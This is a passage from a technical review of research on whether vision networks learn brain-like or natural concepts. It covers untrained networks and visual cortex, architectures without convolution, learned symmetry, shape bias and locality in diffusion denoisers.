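Earlier results were mixed. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) found that replacing learned weights with random ones worsened the fit to V2, the area after V1, and that adding more random layers did not restore it. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* examines the preference of higher visual areas for natural-looking structure. The higher layers of trained networks showed this preference, whether or not their training used labels, but those of random networks did not. However,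 Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, found that an untrained AlexNet resembled IT more closely than the trained versions they tested. They used only 92 pictures, and their result is now mostly of historical interest.

Findings for monkey IT still conflict. It is a late area, yet Kazemian and colleagues found untrained networks that rivalled AlexNet there. Very wide layers could explain part of this result. In their human data, however, the gap between trained and untrained networks is small in early areas and larger in late ones, as in Farahat and Vinck's results. Training adds most in the late areas, which are more closely related to human concepts such as "face" or "tree".

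### An untrained advantage that came from normalisation

Untrained networks may match V1 as well as trained ones, or even better. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared trained and untrained versions of a small convolutional network with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures of objects. By representational similarity analysis, the untrained network's correlation with V1 was 0.053 and the trained network's was 0.022.

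Both numbers are tiny, partly because the scans are noisy. Comparing each person's V1 data with the average of the other two gives a correlation of 0.051. The untrained network did well by that standard, but each picture's brightness alone scored 0.054. The untrained network's advantage also depended on picture size. Leutenegger had trained the other network on pictures 32 pixels wide and tested it on pictures 224 pixels wide. In a follow-up at 32 pixels, the two networks scored the same.

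A companion paper, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), claimed that the standard training method reduces the resemblance to V1 more than either of two methods meant to be closer to the brain's own. A correction in August 2026 withdrew that central finding because a software defect had left the networks trained by those two methods in the wrong mode during measurement. After the defect was fixed, one of these networks lost more resemblance than the network with standard training. According to a further note, even the broader claim that training lowers the resemblance depends on how the data are analysed.

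Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, then traced the original advantage to a choice about normalising the brain data. Some voxels give stronger signals than others whatever the picture, so all responses share a common profile. Suppose four voxels have the profile (10, 0, 10, 0), one picture adds (1, 1, −1, −1) and another adds (−1, −1, 1, 1). The correlation between what the two pictures add is −1, but the correlation between the full responses, (11, 1, 9, −1) and (9, −1, 11, 1), is 0.92.

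If the profile isn't removed, the measured similarity of two pictures depends mostly on how strongly each picture activates V1 as a whole, which is related to the picture's contrast. The untrained network's similarities depended more on overall response strength than the trained network's did, so they matched the brain's more closely. Subtracting each voxel's average within a scanning session removes the profile. The table shows the untrained network's score minus the trained network's score at V1, for the original data and for eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset.

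| Analysis | Three people, 720 objects | Eight people, 515 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity analysis, raw responses | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Similarity analysis, normalised over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Similarity analysis, normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| Linear regression | −0.043 | −0.054 |

The second row differs between the datasets because all 720 object pictures came from a single session for each person. Averages over the whole experiment didn't match that session's profile, so subtracting them left part of the profile in the data. Leutenegger predicted the positive value for raw responses in the second dataset before loading them, and the value was positive for all eight people. Linear regression avoids this problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel.

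In the regression on eight people, the trained network scored 0.395 and the untrained one 0.342, or 87% as high. This agrees with other evidence that random networks come close to trained ones in early visual cortex, though the claim that they score higher does not hold up. A simple model that recorded only brightness and local contrast across a grid scored 0.417, higher than either network, so a model can score well at V1 with very little that anyone would call a concept.

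These results come from one researcher and mainly from one small network, and 24 of the 88 predictions made in advance failed. With a different distance measure, which a common profile can't affect, the untrained network was still ahead by 0.023 in the first dataset but not in the second, and this discrepancy remains unresolved.

### Units for numbers and faces before training

Some claims that a network has learned a human concept are based on single units, such as the units for trees. In 2021 a group at KAIST, a South Korean university, published two papers on such units in untrained versions of AlexNet.

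Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, looked for units that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. A picture with more dots usually has more dark area too, so a unit that responds to area could seem to respond to number. To control for this, they used several sets of pictures, including one that kept the total area of the dots constant. They counted a unit as number-selective only if its response depended on the number and not on which set the picture came from. The untrained network had many such units, and a simple classifier could use them to judge which of two pictures had more dots.

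Kim and colleagues traced these units to earlier ones whose responses steadily rise or fall with number. As a simplified example, let n be the number of dots, and let one early unit compute max(0, 4 − n) and another max(0, n − 4). A later unit that subtracts both from 3, and sets negative results to zero, outputs 3 for four dots, 2 for three or five, and 0 for one or seven. This unit is tuned to four, and random connections will produce some combinations like this by chance.

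*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) compared responses to faces with responses to other things, such as hands, flowers and chairs, after matching the pictures on simple properties like brightness and contrast. It also used scrambled faces, which keep the parts of a face but not their arrangement. Some units in the random networks responded most strongly to intact faces, and a classifier that used these units could detect faces. Other units responded most strongly to various objects that weren't faces.

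That last finding weakens the evidence from a single face unit. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 430 of them even if none had any real preference. Chance probably doesn't explain all the face units, because they were useful for detecting faces. But a random network seems to contain weak detectors for many categories, and a researcher who looks only for faces will find only the face detectors. To show that training produced a concept, researchers need evidence that training added units for that concept, made them more selective or made the network use them.

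This doubt applies less to the CLIP unit that responds to both a picture of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". A random network has no obvious way to connect the two, so training probably produced the unit. A unit that only prefers intact faces to chairs is much weaker evidence of learning.

### Architecture against experience

Untrained networks isolate the effect of architecture. Researchers can also hold the design roughly constant and vary what the network learns from. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) trained a family of DINOv3 models, which are vision transformers that learn from unlabelled images. The study varied model size, amount of training and image type, and compared the models with brain recordings from functional MRI and from magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows the timing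 of its responses.

Model size, length of training and type of image all mattered. The largest models came closest to the brain when they had trained longest on human-centred photographs, while models trained on satellite pictures or microscope images of cells resembled it less. Similarity to early sensory areas appeared early in training, and similarity to later areas took much longer. Transformers were among the weaker designs in Kazemian and colleagues' comparison of untrained networks, so a design that starts poorly can still come to resemble the brain through training. The importance of human-centred photographs suggests that photographers' choices account for some of the agreement.

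Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024) came to a different conclusion in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*. They tested more than 30 networks for 14 properties of human and animal vision and found that architecture influenced these properties more than the training data or training method did. One such property is the Thatcher effect, in which people easily notice inverted eyes and an inverted mouth in a photograph of a face, but only when the face is upright.

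Both results can be correct, because the studies measured different things. A score for predicting the brain averages over many ordinary pictures, so it mostly reflects whatever causes most of the variation in the brain's responses. Suppose the Thatcher effect accounts for 1% of that variation. A network without it would lose at most one percentage point of explained variance, but it would fail a test designed for that effect. A change in architecture could therefore greatly affect a network's results on the list of properties while barely changing its average score.

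Fitting a regression to brain data can hide large differences between architectures, whereas a test for a specific property usually compares the network's responses without fitting them first. For this reason, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* treats architecture, training and fitting as separate possible causes of a high score.

The influence that a study finds strongest also depends on which differences among networks it included. All of the DINOv3 models were transformers, so the study could show the effect of a transformer's size but not what convolution would have added. In a collection of existing networks that mostly learned from everyday photographs, the type of image varies less, so it can explain less of the difference between networks.

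According to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, earlier research found that training data and objective often matter more than architecture for alignment with brains and behaviour. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, found that networks with different architectures and tasks learn a shared set of dimensions for representing natural images. These shared dimensions match the human visual cortex better than dimensions specific to one model do. This is better evidence for natural abstractions than a match from a single convolutional network, although the networks were all trained on photographs, which could explain what they share.

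## Image classifiers built without convolution

Chen and Bonner found shared dimensions in networks with different architectures, but those architectures may still have a lot of built-in structure in common. A sharper test is to remove one part of the convolutional design at a time and check what the network can still learn. Since 2020, researchers have built image classifiers that allow this test.

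### Patches, pixels and full connection

A convolutional network shares its weights across positions, processes small regions and shrinks the picture in stages. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which has no such stages. In its usual form, it cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The same weights turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and the network adds a position embedding, a second list of numbers that marks where the patch was. Self-attention then passes information between all the tokens.

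This design shares weights but has no exact shift symmetry. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other, so every token changes. If it moves 16 pixels, the contents of each patch move intact into the next patch but receive a different position embedding. The design keeps some locality, because the 256 pixels of a patch enter the network together, while pixels in different patches can interact only through self-attention.

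In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this remaining locality by making every pixel a token. The network learns its position embeddings from a random start, so it begins with no information about which pixels are next to each other. It still applies the same weights to every pixel.

A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), also drops weight sharing. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained such networks on far more images than earlier researchers had.

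| Design | Shrinks the picture in stages | Locality | Same weights at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | yes | yes | yes |
| Vision transformer | no | within each patch | yes, for every patch |
| Transformer on single pixels | no | no | yes, for every pixel |
| Fully connected network | no | no | no |

### Accuracy without locality

The 2020 vision transformer matched the best convolutional networks of its time after pre-training on a large collection of pictures and then adapting to a smaller task. Transformers that process images as patches have since become a standard design.

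Nguyen and colleagues compared transformers that take single pixels as input with transformers of the same size that take patches of 2 by 2 pixels. On CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories, the smallest pixel transformer classified 85.1% of test pictures correctly and the smallest patch transformer 83.6%. At the next size up, the scores were 86.4% and 83.7%. When trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs at reduced resolution, the largest pixel transformer scored 76.9% and the patch transformer 75.6%.

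The comparison shows that a network can learn to classify photographs well without any built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The gains don't show that locality limited the patch transformers, because the pixel transformer also did much more computation per picture. Cutting a picture into single pixels instead of 2-by-2 patches gives four times as many tokens.

The main reason to keep patches is that they require much less computation. Single pixels give 256 times as many tokens as 16-by-16 patches, and self-attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows by a factor of about 65,000. Earlier researchers who wanted to use single pixels had to shrink their pictures drastically. Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy was worst when they used single-pixel tokens but kept the number of tokens at 196, which left a picture only 14 pixels wide.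 When the picture size was fixed at 64 by 64 pixels, smaller patches always improved accuracy.

In another experiment, researchers tried to remove locality by applying the same pixel shuffle to every picture before cutting it into patches. An ordinary vision transformer scored 82.8% on intact ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy was still 77.5% after 20,000 swaps of pixel pairs, which moved about 80% of the pixels, but fell to 57.6% after 25,000 swaps, which moved nearly all of them.

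A fixed shuffle should make no difference to a pixel transformer, because its position embeddings start out random. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that shuffling hurts the patch version because it also makes weight sharing useless. In an intact picture, a given weight always applies to the same place within a patch, such as the top left corner. After the shuffle, it applies to a pixel from an unrelated place in each patch, so weights that detect an edge in one patch don't work in the next. They conclude that removing both locality and weight sharing is not yet feasible.

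### Accuracy without weight sharing

Fully connected networks have neither property, and their results depend heavily on the training data. Bachmann and colleagues trained them with and without data augmentation, consisting of random crops, left-right flips and MixUp, a method that blends two pictures and their labels. For pre-training, they used a version of ImageNet with about 12 million photographs in 11,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of test pictures each network classified correctly. ResNet-18 is a fairly small convolutional network.

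| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no pre-training, no augmentation | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| Fully connected, no pre-training, augmentation | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Fully connected, pre-trained without augmentation | 69.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 |
| Fully connected, pre-trained with augmentation | 91.5 | 76.4 | 38.7 |
| Deeper version of the same, averaging over 100 crops of each test picture | 95.5 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
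| ResNet-18, no pre-training, augmentation | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

With enough pictures and augmentation, the fully connected network caught up with ResNet-18 on the two smaller datasets. It stayed well behind on ImageNet, partly because it used pictures 64 pixels wide while ResNet-18 used the originals.

The first and third rows show how little the extra photographs helped by themselves. On CIFAR-10, 12 million additional pictures without augmentation raised accuracy by about 12 points, and the result was still below that of a network with augmentation and no additional pictures. (The networks with augmentation and no pre-training also trained for much longer, which augmentation makes possible by delaying overfitting.)

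These results partly support Wentworth's reply that data overwhelms the prior. In Li and colleagues' theorem, a fully connected network needs far more examples than a convolutional one. Bachmann and colleagues' measurements also suggest that fully connected networks need more data. With ten times the computation, the best fully connected network was about 2.2 times as large and trained on about 4.5 times as many pictures, whereas earlier work on transformers had recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

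High accuracy on ImageNet is also limited evidence that a concept is natural, because the training labels supply the categories. If a network without convolution learns "terrier" from a thousand labelled examples, the category is learnable without convolution, but the network might not have formed it without the labels.

### Measuring a symmetry that the network learned

A vision transformer has no guarantee of shift symmetry, but training could produce something close to it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, proposed a way to measure how close. The calculation for a shift goes as follows:

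1. Shift the picture by a tiny distance t, a small fraction of a pixel, filling in values between pixels by interpolation.
2. Run the network on the shifted picture.
3. If the output is itself a picture, shift it back by t. If it is a list of category scores, leave it alone.
4. Subtract the network's output for the original picture and divide by t.

The Lie derivative is the value this approaches as t shrinks to zero. It is zero for an equivariant network, because shifting the output back exactly undoes the effect of shifting the input. To get one number for a network, Gruver and colleagues square the derivative of each output, average over the outputs, and average over many pictures. They call the result the local equivariance error.

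Suppose a classifier has two outputs, and shifting a picture by 0.01 pixels raises one by 0.001 and lowers the other by 0.003. The rates of change are 0.1 and −0.3 per pixel. Their squares are 0.01 and 0.09, and the error for this picture is the average of the squares, 0.05.

The nonlinear steps can create detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent. The grid then records this detail as a coarser pattern that moves by the wrong amount when the picture moves, an effect called aliasing. Testing with shifts of a fraction of a pixel matters because whole-pixel shifts miss the part of this error that comes from the nonlinear steps.

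The Lie derivative also obeys the chain rule of calculus, so a network's total error is the sum of each layer's contribution, scaled by how much later layers amplify or dampen it. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and the nonlinear steps. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the picture into patches.

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 trained classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers, which exchange information between image patches through small fully connected networks instead of self-attention. More accurate networks had lower shift error. At equal accuracy, convolutional and other designs did not differ significantly in shift error, and some transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. The trends were similar for rotation and shearing.

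Comparing networks at equal accuracy matters because a network that gave every picture the same scores would have zero error on this measure but be useless. The measure is also local, so a low error is weak evidence of how a network handles a picture shifted halfway across the frame. The trends did hold in separate tests with shifts of up to 10 pixels.

So trained transformers reach the shift symmetry of ordinary convolutional networks, partly because those networks fall well short of the exact symmetry that textbooks describe. Adding Zhang's blur to one of them reduced the error, but larger models, more data and better training methods could reduce it more. Shifman and Weiss's test showed that alias-free convolutional networks are harder to match.

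Learned symmetry was weaker on test pictures than on training pictures, and weaker still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The drop was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers.

Gruver and colleagues took a transformer pre-trained to fill in missing parts of pictures and trained it further on the randomly rotated digits that Cohen and Welling had used. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, half the 2.28% of Cohen and Welling's original network. A later design with built-in rotation symmetry misclassified 0.68% without such pre-training.

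### Local filters that come from edges in the data

Accuracy and equivariance describe a network's overall behavior. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) examined the weights to see whether a fully connected network can develop the structure of convolution, with small filters repeated across the image.

The synthetic pictures were 28 pixels wide, and every pattern was equally likely at every position. Each picture began as a smooth random pattern drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the many-dimensional version of the bell curve). Every pixel then went through a function that flattens out at high and low values. A strong version of this function pushes most pixels towards one of two extremes, which leaves blotches with sharp edges. The network, which had 100 hidden units, told pictures with fine blotches from pictures with coarse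 ones with more than 98% accuracy.

After training, about half of the units had large weights in only one small region of the picture. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this concentration by dividing the sum of the fourth powers of a unit's weights by the square of the sum of their squares. A higher value means more concentrated weights. For example, the four weights (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1, while (1, 1, 1, 1) give 4/16, or 0.25. Together, the local units covered the whole picture, and in a one-dimensional version of the task they looked much like the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data. The remaining units had wave-like weights spread across the picture.

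Ingrosso and Goldt identified the cause with a control experiment. They made a second dataset with a Gaussian distribution but the same covariance, so every pair of pixels varied together exactly as before. The statistics of these images still did not depend on position, but the images looked blurry. The network did almost as well on them, though none of its units became local.

A Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond averages and relationships between pairs of pixels, whereas a sharp edge involves many pixels at once. A pattern among several pixels may not show up in any pair. For example, if three pixels are each 1 or −1 and their product must be 1, any two are unrelated, but together they determine the third. Local filters emerged only when the data had this kind of higher-order structure, and they did so partway through training, after the network had learned what it could from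 pairs.

Natural photographs also have sharp edges and non-Gaussian statistics, so this is good evidence that locality can come from the images as well as from a designer. It weakens the circularity objection for local filters in particular, since these statistics can lead a network to learn such filters even when they aren't built in.

However, Bachmann and colleagues found no such structure in the first layer of a fully connected network trained on 12 million photographs without augmentation. With augmentation, the weights in that layer became local, and more so as the dataset grew. One likely reason for the difference is that every pattern was equally common at every position in Ingrosso and Goldt's synthetic pictures, while photographers tend to put objects in the middle. Random crops move the objects around, making the photographs more like the synthetic pictures. If so, augmentation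 supplied part of the symmetry that a convolutional network has from the start.

### Transformers trained on simulated retinal waves

Before birth, waves of activity spread across an animal's retina and help shape its visual system. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, trained small vision transformers without labels on up to 160,000 frames of such waves, simulated with settings for chicks. The training moved the network's outputs for frames within the same 300 milliseconds closer together and pushed its outputs for other frames apart.

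They then tested for three features that neuroscientists have found in newborn visual systems. The untrained transformers had none of them, and the trained ones had all three:

- Early layers became sensitive to edges. Lines at similar angles produced similar responses, and the similarity fell off as the angles diverged.
- Later layers became sensitive to shape. They represented two objects of the same shape and different colours as more alike than two objects of the same colour and different shapes.
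- Units in later layers responded to larger areas of the picture than units in earlier layers, as in a convolutional network.

When Pandey and colleagues shuffled the order of the frames, none of the three features developed. The shuffle left each frame unchanged, so the features depended on smooth movement over time. Retinal waves contain no coloured objects, which might have taught the network to neglect colour, but this alone cannot explain the preference for shape, because the shuffled frames contained none either and produced no such preference.

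The study's untrained baseline shows that these transformers lacked the features before training, so the training produced them. Untrained convolutional networks, by contrast, already match the early visual cortex fairly well.

Some of the designers' choices remain. The pictures were 64 pixels wide and the patches 8 pixels wide, so the network had built-in locality within each patch. The training objective also relies on the sensible assumption that frames close together in time belong together. Pandey and colleagues argue that genes need not be given a central role in this organisation, since adaptation to the waves is enough to produce it. That doesn't follow, because a process that can produce a structure in a simulation may not be the one brains use. They would also need to explain the origin of the retina that generates the waves.

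### Shape against texture

Convolution comes close to building in edge detectors and local filters. A preference for shape over texture is a better test of human-like concepts, because the definition of convolution favours neither. People have this preference, but most networks trained on ImageNet have lacked it.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured networks' preference for shape or texture with 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the number of a network's answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. The answers of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, matched the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%, for a shape bias of 19.5%.

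If convolution favours repeating patterns, as Wentworth suggests, networks without it should rely less on texture. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 with self-attention in place of every convolution. Its shape bias was 20.2%, slightly lower than the 23.2% of a convolutional version trained with the same settings, which is the opposite of what Wentworth's suggestion implies. However, each position could attend only to a window 7 positions wide, so the network still processed images locally, and that locality could itself produce a preference for texture.

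Other results suggest that the reliance on texture comes from the training data. Hermann and colleagues found that convolutional networks could learn to name the shape in pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. When shown large letters made up of small copies of another letter, the networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Networks that relied on texture also contained information about shape. A simple classifier applied to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet could identify the shape in 77.9% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 65.6%.

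Augmentation produced the largest changes. Random crops can keep as little as 8% of a photograph, which often leaves a patch of fur without the animal's outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting the colours, blurring and adding noise made texture less reliable and raised the bias further. The table shows ResNet-50's results for some of these combinations.

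| Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Random crops with colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same, with crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| The same, with the distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| The same, with three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The architecture was the same in every row, but changing the augmentation shifted the network from mostly using texture to mostly using shape, as humans do. Augmentation therefore affected this preference far more than the choice between convolution and self-attention did.

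Malhotra and colleagues found that a network may also prefer shape for reasons that people don't share. In the last row of the table, for example, engineers had made colour and fine detail unreliable, so the network learned to depend on what was left. Agreement on the final label doesn't show whether people's preference for shape has a similar origin.

Hermann and colleagues' percentages describe networks from 2019 and aren't estimates for current models. Among the 16 strong networks they compared, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, though all of them still relied mostly on texture. The 2026 retinal-wave transformers came to favour shape, but the test compared shape with colour, not texture, so it doesn't show whether newer transformers still favour texture over shape.

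### Augmentation and framing as the designer's prior

Even without convolution, the training data reflects a good deal of human judgement. Someone who adds left-right flips has decided that a mirror image of a cat is still a cat. A person training a network to read would leave flips out, because they would turn a "b" into a "d". Someone who adds random crops has decided that an object's position doesn't affect its name, and engineers choose convolution for the same reason.

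In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) varied the augmentation used to train a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Shifting the pictures accounted for most of the benefit of standard augmentation, even though the convolutional network already had approximate shift invariance built in. After training, the two networks were about equally invariant to shifts and changes in size. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the invariance came mainly from the training photographs and that augmentation added to it.

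Augmentation therefore explains less than Bachmann and colleagues' experiment might suggest. The two results are compatible because a fully connected network has much less structure than either network in the 2021 study, so it depends more on augmentation. In both cases, a network without convolution learned from pictures that people had selected, and usually altered, in ways that favour the same symmetry.

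Augmentation doesn't always move a network towards human concepts. Training ResNet-50 on random crops instead of central crops raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6%, but also made it rely more on texture. Choosing the augmentation with the best accuracy can therefore produce a network that agrees less with people about what defines an object category.

Framing is harder to vary than augmentation, because the photographs already exist. Bachmann and colleagues averaged a fully connected network's predictions over 100 random crops of each test picture. This raised accuracy by about 8 points on ImageNet, where objects are often off-centre, but by only about 1 point on CIFAR-10, where they are usually centred. Framing influenced accuracy because the network had trouble with off-centre objects.

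One way around this is to use pictures of things that no person arranged. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave telescope images of 45,000 galaxies to models from several families, including a convolutional one and several transformers. Most of the models had been trained mainly on everyday pictures. The researchers then fitted linear readouts to predict each galaxy's distance (through its redshift), stellar mass and rate of star formation. Larger models generally did better. The better models were also more alike in which galaxies they represented as most similar, although a measure of overall similarity between the models showed no such trend.

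Physical quantities are a more independent standard than human labels, since a galaxy's mass doesn't depend on how anyone framed the picture. Even so, astronomers had cropped each image to a single galaxy. The models also differed in training method and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of convolution.

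## Image generators: is locality in the network or in the pictures?

Fully connected classifiers can develop local filters when their training pictures have sharp edges, even though nobody built locality into them. Whether locality comes from the network or the pictures is also a question for image generators, and researchers can test it more directly there. They can calculate which pictures a generator with a particular bias would produce and compare them with those a trained network produces.

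### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. During training, engineers add random noise to pictures, from a slight amount to enough to hide the picture completely, and the network learns to estimate the clean picture from the noisy one. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the clean picture, moves a small step towards that estimate, and repeats until no noise is left.

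Training favours the estimate with the smallest average squared error. For a finite training set, this estimate is exactly a weighted average of all the training pictures, each weighted by the probability that the noisy picture came from it.

A simple example is a training set of two one-pixel pictures, black (−1) and white (1), with a noisy pixel whose value is 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, white gets 60% of the weight and black 40%, so the best estimate is about 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.2, white gets more than 99.99%, and the estimate is almost exactly 1. As the noise falls, the weights concentrate on the nearest training picture. This pulls the noisy picture closer to that training picture, which concentrates the weights further. With thousands of pixels, this happens early in the process.

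A model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. Real diffusion models produce new pictures, so something must keep them from meeting the objective perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli proposed that locality and shift equivariance together do this in convolutional models.

### Mosaics of training patches

They calculated the best denoiser that satisfies each constraint. The result is a score for every pixel, which gives the direction and strength of its next change. Let y be the noisy picture, made from a clean picture multiplied by a number a (between 0 and 1) plus noise with variance 1 − a². If the denoiser may use only a local patch around each pixel p, the best score is

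score(p) = Σ_d w_p(d) × (a d(p) − y(p)) / (1 − a²),

where the sum runs over all training pictures d. Its parts work as follows:

- The difference a d(p) − y(p) pulls the pixel towards its value in training picture d, shrunk by the factor a.
- Dividing by the noise variance, 1 − a², makes the pull stronger as the noise falls.
- The weight w_p(d) is the probability that the patch around p came from training picture d. It is proportional to exp(−D / (2(1 − a²))), where D is the squared difference between that patch of y and the same patch of a d, added up over the patch's pixels. The weights for each pixel sum to 1.

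The locality constraint gives distant pixels separate weights, so they can move towards different training pictures. Without it, D would cover the whole picture, and every pixel would have the same weights and move towards the same training picture. Equivariance adds candidates to the sum, because the denoiser must treat a shifted training picture like the original.

| Constraint on the denoiser | What it compares | What it can generate |
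|---|---|---|
| None | the whole picture with each training picture | training pictures |
| Equivariance only | the whole picture with every shifted copy of each training picture | shifted copies of training pictures |
| Locality only | each patch with training patches at the same position | mixtures of patches, each at its original position |
| Both | each patch with training patches from every position | mosaics of patches from anywhere |

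Kamb and Ganguli prove that if a local denoiser settles on a final picture, every pixel in it equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings. In their simplest example, the training set is one all-black and one all-white picture. Equivariance alone adds no new pictures here, since shifting a uniform picture doesn't change it. With 3 by 3 pixel patches, the possible final pictures are those in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

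Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide pass this test, because at least six of the nine pixels in any patch share the central pixel's colour. A picture 32 pixels wide with joined edges can be divided into 16 two-pixel columns, each coloured black or white, so a training set of two pictures gives 65,536 such pictures.

### How well the formula predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli had to adjust the formula in two ways before comparing it with real networks. Zero padding breaks equivariance near the borders, so the formula compares patches there only with training patches in a matching position relative to the border. The patch size also has to shrink during generation, because trained networks use wide surroundings when the picture is mostly noise but only about 3 by 3 pixels in the last few steps. Kamb and Ganguli could not derive these sizes, so for each noise level they chose the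 size that best reproduced the trained network's output.

They tested two convolutional designs. In one, a small ResNet, each output pixel can depend on at most 17 by 17 input pixels. The other, a U-Net, shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it, so each output pixel can depend on the whole picture. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrities' faces). For each network, they gave the formula and the network the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The table shows the median r², where 1 is a perfect match.

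| Network | Pictures | Locality and equivariance | Locality only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | MNIST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | FashionMNIST | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
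| U-Net with self-attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

(The paper's abstract matches the table, but its introduction swaps the ResNet figures for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. The networks generated these pictures in 150 steps. With 20 steps, the ResNet medians were 0.90 to 0.94, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the difference.)

This result is strong because the formula predicts individual pictures, including their mistakes. The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generate trousers with three legs, and the formula generates them too when it starts from the same noise. Late in the process, each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so nothing coordinates the number of legs.

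Equivariance matters much less than locality for the U-Nets. It raises the ResNet scores by 0.05 to 0.12 but the U-Net scores by at most 0.03, and it lowers the U-Net's score on CelebA. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, so information about a pixel's position is useful. The U-Net can get this information from the padding at the borders because its layers cover the whole picture, while the ResNet's layers cover too small an area. Training on aligned faces apparently led the U-Net to use the padding this way, which breaks its equivariance.

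The network with self-attention violates the formula's assumption of locality. Many of its pictures still look like the formula's mosaic, except that part of the mosaic forms a recognisable object. This suggests that attention supplies some of the coherence that local patches lack.

The measured patch sizes are a problem for the claim that architecture causes the locality. A U-Net's design doesn't limit it to 3 by 3 pixels in the last steps. The limit used in the formula was measured from the trained network, and training could have produced it.

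### The best linear denoiser

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the pictures. They start from the Wiener filter, the linear denoiser with the smallest average error. It has no layers and no built-in convolution, and its weights depend only on the noise level and on how pixels vary together in the dataset.

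For a single number, the calculation is short. Suppose the clean value has mean 0 and variance S, the noise has variance σ², and the denoiser multiplies the noisy value by G. The average squared error is

(1 − G)² S + G² σ²,

where (1 − G)² S is the cost of shrinking the signal and G² σ² is the noise that remains. As *BMND* (2026), a paper on removing noise, shows in its derivation, the error is smallest when G = S / (S + σ²). The denoiser keeps a strong signal almost whole and suppresses a weak one.

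Now take two neighbouring pixels whose clean values each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The noise has variance 0.2 at each pixel, and u and v are the noisy values. The pixels are related, so the denoiser can't treat them separately, but it can treat their sum and difference separately, because those are uncorrelated:

1. The clean part of (u + v)/√2 has variance 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the clean part of (u − v)/√2 has variance 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The noise has variance 0.2 in both.
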